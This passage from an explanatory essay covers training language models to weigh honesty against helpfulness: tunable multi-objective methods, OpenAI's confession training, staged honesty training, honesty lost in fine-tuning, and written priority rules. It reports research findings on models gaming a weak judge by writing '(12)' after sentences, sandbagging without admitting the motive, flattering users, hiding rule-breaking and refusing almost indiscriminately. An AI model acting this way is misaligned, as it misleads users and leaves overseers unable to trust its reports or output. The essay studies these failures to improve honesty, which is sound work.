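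| Method | Models to train | When someone sets the balance | Use of a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | one per weighting | before training | adds rewards |
| Rewarded soups | one per objective | after training | adds parameters |
| Online DPO with weights in the prompt | one | in each prompt | adds rewards to rank answers |
| Rewards-in-Context | one | in each prompt | converts weights into target scores |
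| ParetoHqD | one per preference | before training | none |

Two examples in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) illustrate how changing the balance after training affects honesty. The paper's model has one output head for helpfulness and another for honesty, and can combine them. When a user asked how to scan files for credit card numbers, the helpfulness head wrote a usable script, but the answer contained a factual mistake and the script printed the card numbers on the screen. The honesty head avoided both problems, and an equal blend of the two heads gave an answer that was both clear and sound. When a user asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head speculated beyond the passage it had, while the honesty head kept to it. Giving honesty less weight would have made the answer about Ronaldo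 more interesting, but would only have made the answer about card numbers worse.

### Who should hold the dial?

Rame and colleagues hope that adjustable models will serve people whose views a single average model does not represent. They warn that personalisation can reinforce people's biases, and support "personalization within bounds".

Length and tone are easy to leave to users, who can see what they are getting and mostly bear the consequences themselves. Honesty is harder, because a user who turns it down can't easily tell what they have lost when a confident guess looks just like a confident fact. In the Stanford study of flattery, the people who talked to a flattering model trusted it more, so users' satisfaction would be poor evidence that the setting was good for them. The person deceived may also be someone else, as with the buyers who haggled with dishonest sellers. Most legitimate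 uses don't need a lower honesty setting. A novelist who asks for a lying character, for example, isn't asking the model to assert anything it believes is false.

So there is a good case for the developer to control honesty and for users to control other qualities. With averaged models, a company could let users blend a terse version with a chatty one after checking that both are honest. If Rame and colleagues' hypothesis held for honesty, an even blend of models that score 0.9 and 0.8 on honesty would score at least 0.85. They didn't test it on an honesty reward, so the company would have to check the blends too.

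Limiting the range of weights protects less well, because a model can still flatter half the writers when w = 0.5. If the weights are in the prompt, the developer also has to stop users from typing in their own weights.

### A separate report, rewarded for honesty alone

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to give honesty a reward that nothing else can outweigh. The model first answers the user, and training scores that answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A system message then prompts the model to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions and policies the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty.

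The confession's reward trains only the confession, not the answer. If admitting a shortcut lowered the answer's reward, the model would have a reason to stay silent, as in Google's accidental experiment with penalised reasoning. If the confession's reward also counted towards the answer, the model might learn to take shortcuts that are easy to confess. Separating the rewards removes both incentives, and the reward a bluff earns for helpfulness can no longer make up for a dishonest report.

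OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As defined, this seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in 18 if the model misbehaved in 80% of its answers, and more than one in five if it misbehaved in 20%.

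The confession's judge has no answer key, so the model could try to fool it as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose a denial then has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge. A model that admits the cheat can point to the exact line of code, so the judge may well accept the admission more than half the time, which would give honesty the higher expected reward. The code task involved the same choice between a sure bluff and a checkable answer, but here the honest option is the easy one.

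One experiment supports this. The researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions on a task that fixed the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which fooled the judge more and more often when it graded the answers. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

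Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to say it had failed a specific objective, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Results on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to get worse. In most of those cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models with high scores. This omission is fairly serious because the motive is what makes the wrong answers sandbagging.

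Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Under the definition of honesty that compares statements with beliefs, those reports are inaccurate but honest.

Confessions don't improve the answer itself. OpenAI says they "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". A model could tell the user that a bridge opened in 1887 and then confess that it guessed the year, and the user would see only the date. A company could request the confession before showing the answer and attach a warning, but this would take extra computation. It could also use confessions to penalise bad answers, but admissions would then reduce the model's reward, restoring the incentive to hide bad behaviour that the design is meant to remove.

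The two rewards still train the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could therefore affect how the model does its main task. It instead puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that is switched off while the model writes the main answer. This prevents both harmful and beneficial side effects on the answer. OpenAI's experiment was small, so it is worth testing at scale whether training a model to confess also makes its answers more honest.

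### Honesty first, helpfulness second

Training in stages is meant to improve the answer itself. An early example is *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used requests that a language model can't fulfil on its own, such as checking tomorrow's tickets or reporting a live subscriber count. The first stage trained the model on 1,000 pairs with one honest and one dishonest answer. The second used 1,000 pairs in which both answers were honest and one was better overall. Gao and colleagues also trained on both sets at once, which amounts to a weighted sum with weights set by the mix of data.

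| Training | Llama 3 8B: honest | Llama 3 8B: quality (of 10) | Mistral 7B: honest | Mistral 7B: quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 4.98 | 32.5% | 3.31 |
| First stage only | 62.5% | 5.52 | 58.3% | 4.64 |
| Both sets at once | 82.5% | 6.58 | 79.2% | 6.73 |
| One stage after the other | 91.7% | 8.23 | 85.8% | 7.43 |

Training on the stages in order did better than training on the mixture, but its lead in honesty was only 11 answers for Llama and 8 for Mistral, out of 120 test questions. Most of Llama's gain in honesty came in the second stage, which is surprising because that stage included no dishonest answers. This is probably because the quality score rewards a good explanation of what the model can't do. The best answer to these requests is both honest and helpful, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the two conflict. The average score on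 MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability, fell from 7.7 to 7.3, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to a trade-off with honesty.

### Does later training undo the first stage?

Honesty can be trained separately. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with answers. Afterwards the model was much more likely to make up answers to questions that have no answer. The fine-tuning did not reward "I don't know", so honesty in effect had a weight of zero.

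Fine-tuning didn't erase the model's information about which questions it couldn't answer. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the researchers had fitted the classifier before fine-tuning. When they trained the model on examples of "I don't know", its honesty rebounded after only 60 updates.

They then compared several repairs. The table shows averages over five tests. F1 measures how well the model identifies unanswerable questions, and the refusal gap is how much more often it declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones.

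| Repair | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the fine-tuning | 63.7% | 5.7 | 29.2% |
| "I don't know" examples afterwards | 70.6% | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| The same, followed by preference pairs | 71.5% | 37.4 | 29.0% |
| Restoring selected neurons | 72.8% | 42.6 | 30.3% |

The second row shows the weighted sum again, and its F1 score is misleading. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declined every question would get an F1 of 67% and a refusal gap of zero. On three of the five tests, the mixed training gave an F1 of about 67% and a gap of less than 7 points. The model seems to have learned to decline almost indiscriminately, much like the models that collapsed under a harsh penalty for errors.

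Training for honesty afterwards worked better but reduced accuracy on the task. The last row shows Shi and colleagues' method, which finds neurons (the network's individual units) that matter for honesty but little for the task. It restores these neurons to the values they had before fine-tuning, with a small correction. This changed about 20% of the parameters and needed only 256 examples. Accuracy barely fell, but the researchers estimate that overall the method recovers only a third of the lost honesty.

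A recent result from OpenAI is more encouraging about training everything together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and admitting uncertainty into ordinary reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without this data on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and honesty. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere. A small share of the data can evidently have a large effective weight if what the model learns from it carries over to other situations.

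Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. Its health answers got worse, but its behaviour outside health held up far better than that of the comparison model. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Priorities in words

Companies also set priorities in written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Such rules could put honesty first and use helpfulness only to choose between equally honest answers. This works well for the bridge question, where the hedge and "I don't know" score equally on honesty and the hedge is chosen because it is more helpful. For the short story, a strict order selects the blunt review because its honesty score is higher (0.9 versus 0.5), regardless of how helpful the reviews are.

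When honesty is a yes-or-no score and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum can express the strict order exactly. Any w above 0.5 works, because an honest answer then scores at least w and a dishonest one at most 1 − w. A rule in words is better mainly when a single number fits badly, such as when it has to distinguish a tactful omission from a lie.

The model still has to learn the rules, and OpenAI's published account of how this happens is fairly general. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models learn to reason before they answer, which lets them follow specific guidelines and policies. For users under 18, the company turned principles from the Model Spec into detailed safety policies and built them into post-training. The article on confessions lists compliance with such policies among the many considerations that one reward signal has to combine.

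A strict rule that honesty comes first can end up as one weighted term in a sum. Suppose a developer implements "honesty first" as a weight of w = 0.6 on honesty, and the model has to choose between a useless honest answer and a very helpful lie. The honest answer scores 0.6 and the lie 0.4. If the two were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the trained model still lies 12% of the time.
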